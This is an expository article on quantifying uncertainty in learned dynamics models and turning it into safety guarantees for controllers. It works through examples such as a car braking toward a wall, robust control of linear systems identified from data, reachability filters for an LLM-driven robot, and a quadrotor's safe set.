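# Uncertainty in Learned Dynamics Models and the Safety Guarantees Built on It

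## What a learned dynamics model is and how its errors become a safety bound

A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state of a physical system from its present state and the controller's action. For most of the history of control engineering, people derived such functions from the laws of mechanics and measured the masses, lengths and friction coefficients. A learned dynamics model is instead a function fitted to recordings of the system's behaviour. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, use a robot arm to show why this is useful. The arm's textbook equations leave out contact with the surroundings, contain errors in the moments of inertia, and become less accurate as the hardware wears. Data from the arm can correct much of this error.

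The fitted function still has some error, which varies from place to place and which nobody knows exactly. Guaranteeing that a drone will stay clear of a wall requires estimating that error and accounting for it in the guarantee. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, a tutorial by Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), covers tools for this from uncertainty quantification, robust optimisation, reachability analysis and neural network verification.

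### A car that weighs about a tonne

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a car whose mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg. We can place this car on a straight road that ends at a wall. The state is the set of numbers that is enough to predict what happens next, here the distance to the wall and the speed. The action is the force from the engine or the brakes. The dynamics model is Newton's second law. Over one second, the speed changes by the force divided by the mass, so a push of 2,000 newtons adds between 1.90 and 2.11 metres per second. The controller, or policy, is the rule that chooses the force from the observed distance and speed.

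Suppose that the brakes can deliver at most 5,000 newtons and that the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. The stopping distance is mass times speed squared, divided by twice the braking force, which gives 38 metres for the lightest car in the range, 40 metres for a one-tonne car and 42 metres for the heaviest. If the controller assumes a mass of one tonne and starts braking 40 metres from the wall, the heaviest car, which is five per cent heavier than assumed, will hit the wall at about 4.4 metres per second.

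### Randomness and ignorance

If the driver applies the same force twice, the car reaches slightly different speeds because of gusts, the road surface and many small effects that nobody tracks. Badings and colleagues call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness in the system itself, which more data does not remove. The unknown mass is epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance about the system, and a weighbridge would remove most of it. Parker (2025), in the conference talk *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, illustrates the same distinction with two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody has checked which. The sensible forecast for the first toss of either coin is fifty-fifty. That toss shows which kind of trick coin it is, but the fair coin's next toss remains just as uncertain.

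The distinction matters for safety because the two kinds of error accumulate differently over time. Independent gusts push in different directions and partly cancel, while a wrong mass pushes every prediction in the same direction. The two kinds of error can also call for different mathematics. Badings and colleagues argue that without information about which masses are likelier, there is no logical basis for assigning them probabilities, so the uncertainty should be described as a set of possible values. Bayesian statisticians do assign probabilities to the mass, but they have to justify their choice.

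Several recent papers question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are this distinct. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that aleatoric uncertainty depends on how the problem is posed, since measuring an additional feature can remove some of the "irreducible" noise. A wind sensor on the car, for example, makes gusts partly predictable. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) collects evidence that standard estimators do not separate the two. Scores meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as scores meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, and epistemic scores detected disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a more basic objection, which is that researchers use the two terms for half a dozen different quantities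 and that even a model trained on unlimited data need not match the process that generated the data. This last point matters for a safety bound because the usual claim that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with enough data assumes a model flexible enough to represent the real system, and a model that is too rigid can end up confident and wrong.

### Three models that supply their own error estimate

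A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user first picks a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. In the common choice, the correlation falls off with the squared distance between the inputs. Conditioning on the data then gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every input. At a new input z, the mean is k(z,Z)(K + σ²I)⁻¹Y and the variance is k(z,z) − k(z,Z)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(Z,z), where Z is the set of inputs in the data, Y is the measured outputs, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points, k(z,Z) is the kernel values between z and the data, and σ² is the noise variance. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single data point, the standard deviation is 0.10 at that point, 0.87 where the correlation has dropped to one half, and close to 1 far away. Because Y does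 not appear in the variance, once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the error estimate depends on where the data lie and not on how well the predictions fit them. A badly chosen kernel can therefore give narrow intervals around wrong values. Large data sets also take a lot of computation, because K has a row for every data point.

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single value that ordinary training finds for each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) with a probability distribution over the weights. To make a prediction, practitioners draw many sets of weights from that distribution, run the network with each, and average the outputs. The spread of the outputs is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this with networks that keep fixed weights and output an uncertainty measure directly. Nobody can compute the exact distribution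 over the weights of a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it, which adds another source of error. A safety argument needs the spread of the predicted states, which can be narrow even when the distribution over weights is wide, because very different weights can produce the same function.

An ensemble is a cruder method, very common for complicated robots, that trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their predictions differ. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) describes a version in which each network trains on its own random resample of the data and outputs a mean and a covariance for the next state. The covariances capture aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement among the means captures epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict speeds of 11.9 and 12.1 metres per second, each with a standard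 deviation of 0.1, the noise contributes a variance of 0.01, the disagreement another 0.01, and the combined standard deviation is 0.14. Ensembles can work well on hardware. The paper reports that a controller trained inside such a model outperformed a conventional predictive controller at racing the Mini Wheelbot, a small unstable unicycle robot, after 11 minutes of real driving. But the networks usually share an architecture and most of their data, so they can all make the same mistake, and their disagreement does not by itself bound the error.

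### From data to a guarantee

A safety guarantee is usually derived from such a model by building an uncertainty set around the model from the data, then carrying out a worst-case or probabilistic analysis over that set. Parker's talk gives an example in which one action, tried 1,000 times, took the system to one state 210 times and to another 790 times. The model therefore gives the first state a probability of 0.21. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, puts the true probability within √(ln(2/γ)/(2N)) of this estimate with probability at least 1 − γ, where N is the number of trials. For γ = 5% and N = 1,000 the margin is 0.043, so the uncertainty set runs from about 0.167 to 0.253. The analysis then finds the controller with the highest worst-case probability of reaching its goal over such sets, and that probability is the guarantee.

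That guarantee contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the chance that the controller succeeds, given that the true system lies in the uncertainty set. The other is the confidence, 95% here, that the true system is in that set. "At least 90% success with 95% confidence" therefore leaves a 5% chance that the data were misleading and the 90% figure is false.

The search for the best decision under the worst member of the set is robust optimisation, and its general form is a min-max problem:

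min over u, max over θ in Θ, of J(u, θ)

Here u is the decision, Θ is the uncertainty set, θ is one member of it and J is the cost. The order of the two operations means that the designer chooses u first, and θ then takes the worst value in Θ for that u. Safety is often a constraint that must hold for every θ, and the designer then uses the cost to choose among the controllers that satisfy it. For the car, this means braking at 42 metres. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses the same structure on a larger scale. It requires a planned policy to stay safe over its whole horizon, and finish in a known safe set, for all dynamics functions in the current uncertainty set.

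Scampicchio and colleagues point out that robust control requires a known bound on the disturbance, which may be a restrictive assumption, and that it can produce overly cautious controllers. The stochastic alternative is a chance constraint, which requires the system to respect a limit with at least a stated probability. It can handle noise that has no upper bound, but it allows a certain rate of violations.

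The reachable set contains every state the system can reach, given the model errors allowed for. For example, after one second of full braking from 20 metres per second, the car's possible speeds run from 14.7 to 15.2 metres per second. For more complicated systems, nobody can compute this set exactly, and methods differ in how they enclose or sample it. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), for example, propagates a finite number of functions drawn from a Gaussian process.

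The safe set contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure under any allowed error. For the car, this means every state in which the distance to the wall is at least 0.105 times the speed squared. A safety filter can use this set to supervise any other controller, however unreliable. It passes an action if the car would be in the safe set one step later for every allowed mass, and otherwise it brakes. If the car actually weighs 950 kg, the filter intervenes up to four metres too early at 20 metres per second. This early braking is an example of conservatism, in which a method forbids safe behaviour because its uncertainty set is larger than necessary.

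Formal verification proves such statements about a model by mathematical argument or exhaustive computation, without relying on test drives. Parker notes that the analysis has to assume the model is correct. If the heaviest car carries 200 kg of luggage, it needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though the proof that every car between 950 and 1,050 kg stops within 42 metres is still valid. Probabilistic guarantees also depend on assumptions about the system. The theorems in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), for example, apply to a trajectory drawn from a stated distribution.

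### How a one-step error grows

A model that predicts one step ahead can predict ten by taking its own output as the next input. Each step then adds a fresh error and also passes on the old one, stretched or shrunk by the dynamics. Let ε be the largest one-step error, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can increase the distance between two states (mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant). If the prediction is off by e now, it is off by at most ε + L·e one step later. Starting from an exact measurement and repeating this K times gives

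ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)) = ε(L^K − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Kε when L is exactly 1. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive the bound in this form. With a one-step error of at most 0.2 it gives:

| Growth factor L | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | just under 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 233 |

When L is below 1, the effect of old errors shrinks with each step, and the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L). Raising L from 1 to 1.1 loosens the bound modestly over ten steps but makes it far too loose over fifty. Bringing the bound from 233 back down to 10 would require a one-step error about 23 times smaller. Li and colleagues consider L above 1 normal for chaotic systems and for robots that push and grasp things.

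The formula can use the growth factor of either the learned model or the real system, whichever is smaller. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves this for random dynamics, measuring error by how far one would have to move one probability distribution to turn it into the other. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so no better formula holds in general. The learned model's growth factor is more convenient because an engineer can estimate or limit it, whereas the real system's has to come from physics or assumption. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses the model's. This choice requires the one-step error to stay below ε at the states the real system visits, while using the real system's growth factor requires the same at the states the model predicts, which may be far from any data. In both cases ε bounds the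 maximum error over a whole region, but training usually reports an average.

Measured errors often grow more slowly than the bound. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), Lambert, Pister and Calandra trained networks on a three-dimensional linear system whose stability they could set. When the system was stable, the error soon levelled off. Predictions degraded quickly as the system approached instability, and once it was unstable, the error diverged too fast to plot. They concluded that the system's dynamics affect the error more than any choice about the network.

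Li and colleagues report prediction errors for MoSim, a neural simulator that predicts step by step, on a simulated running robot called Cheetah. With random actions, its mean squared error rose from 0.05 at one step to 0.23 at 16 steps and 0.32 at 100, and stayed there at 200. On data from a controller trained to run well, which is the kind of motion a deployed robot would use, the error was 0.28 at one step, 1.8 at 16 and 11 at 100, and by 200 steps the simulation had become numerically unstable. The robot was the same in both tests and the model had trained on matching data each time, so the difference comes from the kind of motion it had to predict.

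Two methods partly avoid compounding error. Li and colleagues train a network to predict the state K steps ahead directly from the present state and a list of actions, so errors don't compound from step to step. Its error at 100 steps was 0.45 on the skilled Cheetah data. However, they acknowledge that the longer prediction is harder to learn and that no formula bounds its error in advance. Predictive controllers instead use feedback. They plan over a short horizon, apply the first action, measure the state and replan, so each new plan starts with only the sensors' measurement error. The growth formula then applies only over the planning horizon. Lambert and colleagues put the usual horizon at 20 to 30 steps, which still gives a bound of 11 to 33 for L = 1.1 and ε = 0.2.

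### Coverage at a point, at all points and along a run

So far ε has been a hard maximum, but data rarely provide one. Instead, they provide intervals that contain the true value with some probability, called the interval's coverage. How useful that coverage is depends on which cases it applies to.

Pointwise coverage concerns one input fixed in advance. The usual 95% interval of a Gaussian process, 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, provides only this. Uniform coverage is much stronger, because it requires that the intervals at all inputs hold at once with probability 95%. A controller needs something close to uniform coverage because its inputs are not fixed in advance. An optimiser compares thousands of candidate actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, which favours places where the model's error makes the outcome look better than it is. Scampicchio and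 colleagues give the typical uniform bound for Gaussian processes, in which the error stays below a constant times the posterior standard deviation everywhere in the domain. In such bounds, the constant typically depends on quantities that are usually unknown, and users tend to set it by rule of thumb.

Trajectory coverage lies between the two. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) distinguishes it from coverage at each time step. Trajectory coverage requires the state to lie inside its region at every step of the run, with a probability of at least, say, 95%. If each of 50 steps has 95% coverage and the misses are independent, the state stays inside for the whole run with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. That probability would be 95% if the misses always occurred together, and could be zero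 if they were spread out so that every run had at least one.

The union bound handles this without assuming anything about how misses at different steps are related. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so 99.9% coverage at each of 50 steps guarantees at least 95% coverage for the whole run. If the errors are Gaussian, raising per-step coverage from 95% to 99.9% widens the intervals from ±1.96 to ±3.29 standard deviations, an increase of about two thirds. Much of that extra width is unnecessary when misses cluster, as one would expect if a wrong mass causes them. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives this as a reason to calibrate one error score for the whole trajectory with conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data.

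### Calibration, and why an average is not enough

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 95% of its 95% intervals contain the true value. Accurate point predictions do not ensure calibration. The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, computes a covariance with each estimate. Weisman and colleagues note that when the assumed dynamics differ from the real ones, the resulting confidence regions can be overconfident or uselessly wide even when the estimates remain accurate. Neural networks have a similar problem, and a common fix is to adjust their stated uncertainty using held-out data.

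Such a repair restores coverage only on average. A drone might spend 95% of its time in open air and 5% close to walls, where the airflow is different. If its model's intervals are always right in open air and always wrong near walls, the model has exactly 95% coverage and passes the calibration test, even though it fails where accuracy matters. Statisticians call the average figure marginal coverage and the figure for a given kind of case conditional coverage. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) warns that conformal guarantees hold for the average case and that some regions of the input space may be poorly covered.

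An exact guarantee of 95% coverage in every state is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from this known result and looks for weaker guarantees that are achievable. When inputs are continuous, the data almost never contain the same state twice, so they cannot by themselves rule out unusual behaviour at a particular state. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), any method that promised coverage in every state regardless of the distribution would have to return trivial prediction sets, too wide to be useful. A useful guarantee for every state therefore requires an assumption about how the system's behaviour at one state relates to its behaviour at nearby states. In a Gaussian process, the kernel expresses this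 assumption explicitly.

The average also applies only to the mix of states in the calibration data, and a new controller changes that mix. If it sends the drone close to walls 20% of the time, the coverage of the same intervals is 80%. Controllers trained inside a learned model are especially likely to cause such a shift. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe how such a controller learns to exploit the model's inaccuracies, so that it scores well in the model and poorly on the real machine. To prevent this, they cut off simulated runs wherever the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, which works to the extent that the networks disagree where they are wrong.

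## Robust control of a linear system identified from data

In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise. A dynamics model of such a system is therefore just two matrices of weights, and statistical theory describes how accurately data determine them. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use that theory to design a controller from a limited number of test runs and to bound how much worse it can be than the best controller for the true system. They write the dynamics as

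x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t

Here x_t is the state at step t, u_t is the action and w_t is Gaussian noise. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes how the action changes it. The linear quadratic problem is to find the controller with the lowest long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q weights the state's distance from zero and R weights the control effort. An engineer who knows A and B can find the best controller by solving a standard equation, the Riccati equation. This controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K at every step.

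Under the controller u = Kx, the state evolves according to the matrix A + BK. The controller stabilises the system if all eigenvalues of that matrix have magnitude below one, because the effect of any disturbance then dies away. If an eigenvalue has magnitude above one, disturbances in the corresponding direction grow at every step, and so does the cost.

### One state and one action

Suppose data from the system x' = ax + bu show that a lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and b between 0.4 and 0.8. Without control, the state grows by 10 to 30 per cent per step. The controller u = −kx multiplies the state by a − bk at each step, so the system is stable if a − bk lies between −1 and 1.

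On the midpoint estimate (a = 1.2, b = 0.6), a gain of k = 0.6 gives a factor of 0.84, which looks safe. But if the true values are a = 1.3 and b = 0.4, the factor is 1.06, and a disturbance grows to 18 times its original size after 50 steps. A gain this low is a realistic choice, because the optimal gain for the midpoint model falls towards 0.61 when the quadratic cost penalises control effort heavily. That gain is also unstable for a = 1.3 and b = 0.4.

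Two corners of the uncertainty set determine which gains are safe. With the fastest growth and the weakest action, stability requires 1.3 − 0.4k < 1, so k must exceed 0.75. With the slowest growth and the strongest action, the controller can overcorrect, and stability requires 1.1 − 0.8k > −1, so k must be below 2.625. Every gain between 0.75 and 2.625 stabilises every system in the set. The gain k = 2 has the smallest worst-case factor, 0.5, but for a given state it applies more than three times as much control input as k = 0.6.

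### How far the estimate can be from the truth

Dean and colleagues start each test run at the zero state, apply random actions for a fixed number of steps and record the states. Least squares then picks the matrices Â and B̂ that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded next states. To measure the error, they use the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Successive states within a run depend on each other, which complicates the statistics, so their proof uses only the last step of each run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in B then satisfies

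‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ 16 (σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) ln(36/δ) / N)

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and the test actions, n and p are the numbers of state and action variables, and N is the number of runs. The bound for A has the same form, except that the denominator σ_u becomes a measure of how strongly the actions and noise excite the system's least responsive direction. Both bounds shrink as 1/√N, so halving them takes four times as many runs. The bound for A also implies a trade-off: unstable systems amplify the test signals, which makes them easier to identify, but they are harder to control.

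The constants in these bounds are too large for practical use. With three state variables, three actions, unit noise and δ = 5%, the theorem requires at least 119 runs. At 119 runs it bounds the error in B by about 11, which is too loose to be informative when B has norm 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million runs. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical bounds are orders of magnitude larger than the actual errors.

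In their experiments they use the bootstrap instead. They simulate new data from the fitted model, fit a second model to the simulated data and record how far the second fit lies from the first. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the distances as the error estimate. With enough runs, the estimate was about twice the true error in their example. However, the bootstrap's 95% confidence level is only approximate, and for mission-critical systems they refer readers back to the proven bounds. The uncertainty set that the theorem covers is thus much larger than the one that makes the method useful.

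### Designing for every system within the bound

Given error bounds ε_A and ε_B, the goal is to find the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over all systems within those distances of the estimate. Solving this min-max problem of robust optimisation exactly is computationally intractable, so Dean and colleagues solve a more cautious version in two steps.

The first step is a change of variables from the System Level Synthesis framework. The optimiser searches for the responses Φ_x and Φ_u rather than for K. The responses describe how a disturbance affects the state and the action at each later time step. In the scalar example, the state's responses are 1, a − bk, (a − bk)² and so on. Some controller produces a given set of responses exactly when they satisfy a linear equation, so searching for them is much easier than searching for K directly.

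The second step accounts for the model error. When a disturbance moves the state and the controller reacts, the errors in A and B make the next state differ from the model's prediction. This difference acts as a further disturbance, which causes another in the same way. If each disturbance is at most γ times as large as the one before, with γ below 1, the total effect is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times the original. The controller then stabilises the true system, and the square root of its average cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) times what the estimated model predicts. The optimiser searches for the responses and γ that minimise this bound.

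This argument uses only the size of the errors. It does not use the fact that the true A and B stay the same from step to step, so it also guards against systems in which they change, which cannot occur here. The paper identifies this as a source of conservatism that sharper tools could reduce.

A further theorem compares the resulting controller with K★, the best controller for the true system. The relative excess cost is at most 5(ε_A + ε_B‖K★‖)H, where H measures how strongly the true system amplifies disturbances under K★. This bound also shrinks as 1/√N, but the theorem holds only while it is at most 1. In the three-state example below, that requires an error in A of no more than about 0.006, and the proven error bounds fall to that level only after tens of millions of runs. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how fast the controller improves with more data than for the safety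 of a controller built from 60 runs.

### An unstable system with three states

In Dean and colleagues' simulated example, each of three state variables grows by 1 per cent per step and slightly affects its neighbours. Each has its own control input, and the objective penalises effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviation. In the most unstable direction, the state grows by a factor of 1.024 per step, and the optimal controller reduces this factor to about 0.96, which leaves little room for error. An engineer who estimated the uncontrolled factor at 0.98 would think the system stable without control and choose a gain so small that the true state still grew by 0.7 per cent per step.

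The experimenters repeated the whole identification 100 times, with runs of six steps. After 60 runs, the nominal controller, which is designed from the estimate alone, stabilised the true system in roughly 80 of the 100 repetitions. In the other 20 or so, the design procedure gave no warning that the controller would fail.

The robust method found stabilising controllers with few observations. When the error bounds are too large, its optimisation problem has no solution, so the engineer knows to collect more data. Any controller it returns stabilises the true system, provided ε_A and ε_B are upper bounds on the errors. But when the nominal controller worked, it often had a lower cost than the robust ones. Using bootstrap estimates in place of the true errors raised the cost only modestly.

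Much of the extra cost came from minimising the worst-case bound. With γ fixed at 0.999, the method still had to ensure stability but otherwise minimised the cost predicted by the estimate. The resulting controllers performed nearly an order of magnitude better than those that minimised the bound. This version keeps the stability guarantee but has no theorem about its cost. All of these results come from simulations of a truly linear system, with noise of known variance and exact measurements of the state.

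### The case for ignoring the error

Mania, Tu and Recht, who had also worked on the robust controller, defended the nominal one in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). They prove that if ε bounds the errors in A and B, the excess cost of treating the fitted model as the truth is at most a constant times ε², whereas the guarantee for the robust controller is a constant times ε. The bound is quadratic because the cost is flat around its minimum. An error of ε in the model shifts the gain by an amount proportional to ε, and a small shift from the best gain raises the cost in proportion to the square of the shift. Since ε shrinks as 1/√N, a hundred times as much data cuts the bound on the excess cost a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for the robust controller.

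Both theorems require a small ε, but the certainty-equivalence theorem requires a much smaller one. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2019) records the reviewers' concern that its constants are large, larger than those in the earlier paper, and difficult to interpret. In the three-state example, two factors in the bound are about 39,000 and one million, and the theorem applies only for errors below roughly one millionth. Mania and colleagues chose a short formula over a tight one, and the nominal controller clearly tolerates larger errors, since it worked in about 80 of 100 repetitions. But an engineer with 60 runs cannot use the theorem to determine whether her controller is among the 80, and the required ε also depends on the true A and B, which she does not know.

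In the scalar example, the objection starts to apply when k = 0.6 stabilises every system in the set. If more data shrink both intervals around the same midpoints, this happens once the intervals are about 27 per cent narrower, which takes about 1.9 times as much data at the usual 1/√N rate. Before that point, the cost is infinite for some systems in the set, so the ε² rate doesn't help. Mania and colleagues themselves conclude that robustness is important when the uncertainty is moderate. They also give an example in which the certainty-equivalent design problem has no solution. The true system is x' = x + εu, but the estimate is x' = x, which no controller can stabilise because the input has no effect.

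An engineer may not have to choose between the two approaches. Mania and colleagues point out that the version with γ fixed near 1 effectively returns the certainty-equivalent controller once the errors are small enough for the stability constraint to have no effect. This version therefore protects against instability when data are scarce, and still improves at the faster rate when they are plentiful. The engineer can also design the certainty-equivalent controller first and then check it with Dean and colleagues' stability condition, although the condition is conservative, so a stable controller can fail it.

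### Keeping every model that fits the data

A controller can keep a drone stable at a low average cost and still let it hit a wall. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so over a long enough time the state will cross any fixed boundary. Set-membership identification makes the stronger assumption that the noise always lies within a known bound, and keeps every model that could have produced the data under that assumption.

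Suppose that the noise in the scalar system never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. In one test, the state starts at 1, the action is 0 and the next state is 1.2, so a must lie between 1.1 and 1.3. In a second test, the state starts at 0, the action is 0.5 and the next state is 0.3, so b must lie between 0.4 and 0.8. These two ranges form the uncertainty set used above. If the noise bound holds, the set contains the true system with certainty, not just with high probability.

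A third measurement can exclude the corner a = 1.3, b = 0.4, where the gain k = 0.6 failed. If the state starts at 1, the action is −1 and the next state is 0.55, then a − b must lie between 0.45 and 0.65, but at that corner it is 0.9. The largest factor that k = 0.6 can produce is now 0.91, so this gain stabilises every remaining system.

We next compute where the remaining systems could take the state. With k = 1, the original set of a and b gives factors between 0.3 and 0.9. If the state starts between −1 and 1, its magnitude after one step is therefore at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1, so it stays between −1 and 1 forever.

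For systems with several state variables, many researchers use zonotopes to describe sets compactly. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Two generators in the plane give a parallelogram and three can give a hexagon. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) defines a matrix zonotope in the same way but with matrices in place of vectors, so a matrix zonotope can describe a set of linear models. The two-measurement set above has the centre [1.2 0.6] and the generators [0.1 0] and [0 0.2]. To propagate all the models together, the algorithm multiplies the matrix zonotope by the zonotope of possible states and actions, then adds the noise zonotope. Adding two zonotopes only requires adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. The result encloses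 the reachable set and is usually somewhat larger.

Multiplication causes more trouble because it pairs each generator of the model set with each generator of the state set. Xie (2026), in *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, notes that the number of generators grows exponentially. With two generator matrices, it roughly triples at each step and exceeds 50,000 after ten steps. Programs therefore replace the list of generators with a shorter one that describes a set enclosing the original, but existing methods give very loose enclosures when the models come from data. Xie changes the coordinate system before shortening the list and reports sets with about a tenth of the volume for a similar number of generators.

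Simplifying the set of models can also lose information. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) converts a matrix zonotope into a separate interval for each matrix entry, which yields polynomial inequalities that a solver can use. Separate intervals cannot represent a link between entries. After the third measurement above, a can still be as high as 1.3 and b as low as 0.45, but not both at once. A program that stores only the two intervals has to allow for both at once, which raises the worst factor for k = 0.6 from 0.91 to 1.03. Zonotopes are also always convex, and *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) attempts to go beyond that restriction.

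### A robot that takes its plans from a language model

Reachability analysis can be used without knowing how a controller chooses its actions, so it suits controllers that nobody can analyse. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) use the language model GPT-4o to drive two small wheeled robots. A text prompt contains the robot's position and heading, its distance sensor readings and the distance to the goal, and the model outputs speeds and turning rates for the next three to five steps.

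A safety filter computes the reachable set for each step of this plan. If any set overlaps an obstacle, the filter adjusts the actions by gradient descent until the overlap disappears. If it cannot find a safe adjustment in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which ends in a full stop. The proof is by induction, since the robot starts with a safe plan and only ever replaces it with another safe one. The proof does not depend on the quality of the language model's answers. Poor answers can still prevent the robot from reaching its goal, and in experiments, changes in the wording of the prompt sometimes made planning fail.

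Wheeled robots have nonlinear dynamics, so the filter fits a local linear model around each planned action and enlarges the reachable set by two margins. The first covers the largest differences between the local model and the recorded data. The second covers what the dynamics might do between recorded points. It equals half the product of the Lipschitz constant and the covering radius, which is the greatest distance from any possible state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair.

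The team collected 600 steps of noisy data in an empty environment. They tested the filter on a simulated TurtleBot3 in two environments, one with cubic obstacles and one resembling a house, and on a real JetRacer car in a laboratory with motion-capture cameras. In the timing tests on the TurtleBot3, the calculation took from 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and three steps to 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. The robot had no collisions in any of the six combinations tested. The language model could supply at most about 1.5 plans per second, so the filter was fast enough to check them. The filter also let the robot pass within 0.1 metres of obstacles, while a simpler filter that looked only one step ahead needed 0.5 metres and did not always prevent collisions.

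The guarantee holds only if the obstacles are stationary, the sensors detect all of them at once, the robot can always brake within a known number of steps, and the noise stays within its bound. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind also does not cover teams of different robots with unequal sensors, or link the size of the safety margin to a vision-language model's confidence in its perception.

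The condition on the Lipschitz constant is the hardest to check. Hafez and colleagues estimate the constant from the same 600 steps and assume that the data suffice to bound it from above. But the real dynamics can change more steeply than the recorded points show, for example if a wheel starts to slip at a speed and turning rate that the robot never reached during data collection. The reachable set would then be too small, and the filter could accept a plan that ends in a collision.

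## A quadrotor that learns to fly inside a computed safe set

Hafez and colleagues' filter computes new reachable sets for every plan. An engineer can instead compute the safe set once, for every state, and store it in a table for the filter to use in flight. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) did this for a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, while it learned to follow a changing target height close to a laboratory floor. They wanted a filter that works with any learning algorithm and interferes as little as possible. They estimated the error bound from flight data, which can mislead, so they also tested during flight whether the bound still agreed with the vehicle's measurements.

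### A known model and an unknown force

The model has two state variables, the height x₁ and the vertical velocity x₂. The velocity changes at the rate

ẋ₂ = k_T u + g + k₀ + d(x)

where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and g is −9.8 m/s². The team determined the constants k_T and k₀ on the ground, by placing the vehicle on a scale and running the motors at different settings. The last term, d(x), is the disturbance, which stands for every force that the rest of the formula leaves out. The theory treats d as a fixed but unknown function of the state, so the same height and velocity always produce the same error. All of the uncertainty about the dynamics is therefore epistemic.

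Every measurement in flight gives a noisy sample of d. If the model predicts an upward acceleration of 1.0 m/s² and the vehicle accelerates at 0.4 m/s², the residual is −0.6 m/s². Fisac and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to these residuals. At each state, the controller has to withstand every disturbance in the Gaussian process's pointwise 95% interval, which relies on a suitable kernel.

### A game against the worst disturbance

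Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the safe set by treating control as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who picks the disturbance. Let l(x) be the distance to the floor or to the ceiling 2.8 metres above it, whichever is nearer, counted as negative beyond either one. The value function V(x) is the smallest value l reaches on a flight that starts at x, if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as the disturbance set allows. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero.

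Suppose the quadrotor is falling at 2 m/s and full thrust slows it at a net 5 m/s². It needs 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.40 metres to stop. If the disturbance d can add up to 1.5 m/s² of downward acceleration, the net braking can fall to 3.5 m/s² and the vehicle needs 0.57 metres. At a height of 1 metre, V is therefore 0.43 metres. At half a metre, V is −0.07 metres, so the state is outside the safe set. If flight data narrowed the bound on d to ±0.5 m/s², the stopping distance would be 0.44 metres and the same state would count as safe, giving the learning algorithm more states in which to fly.

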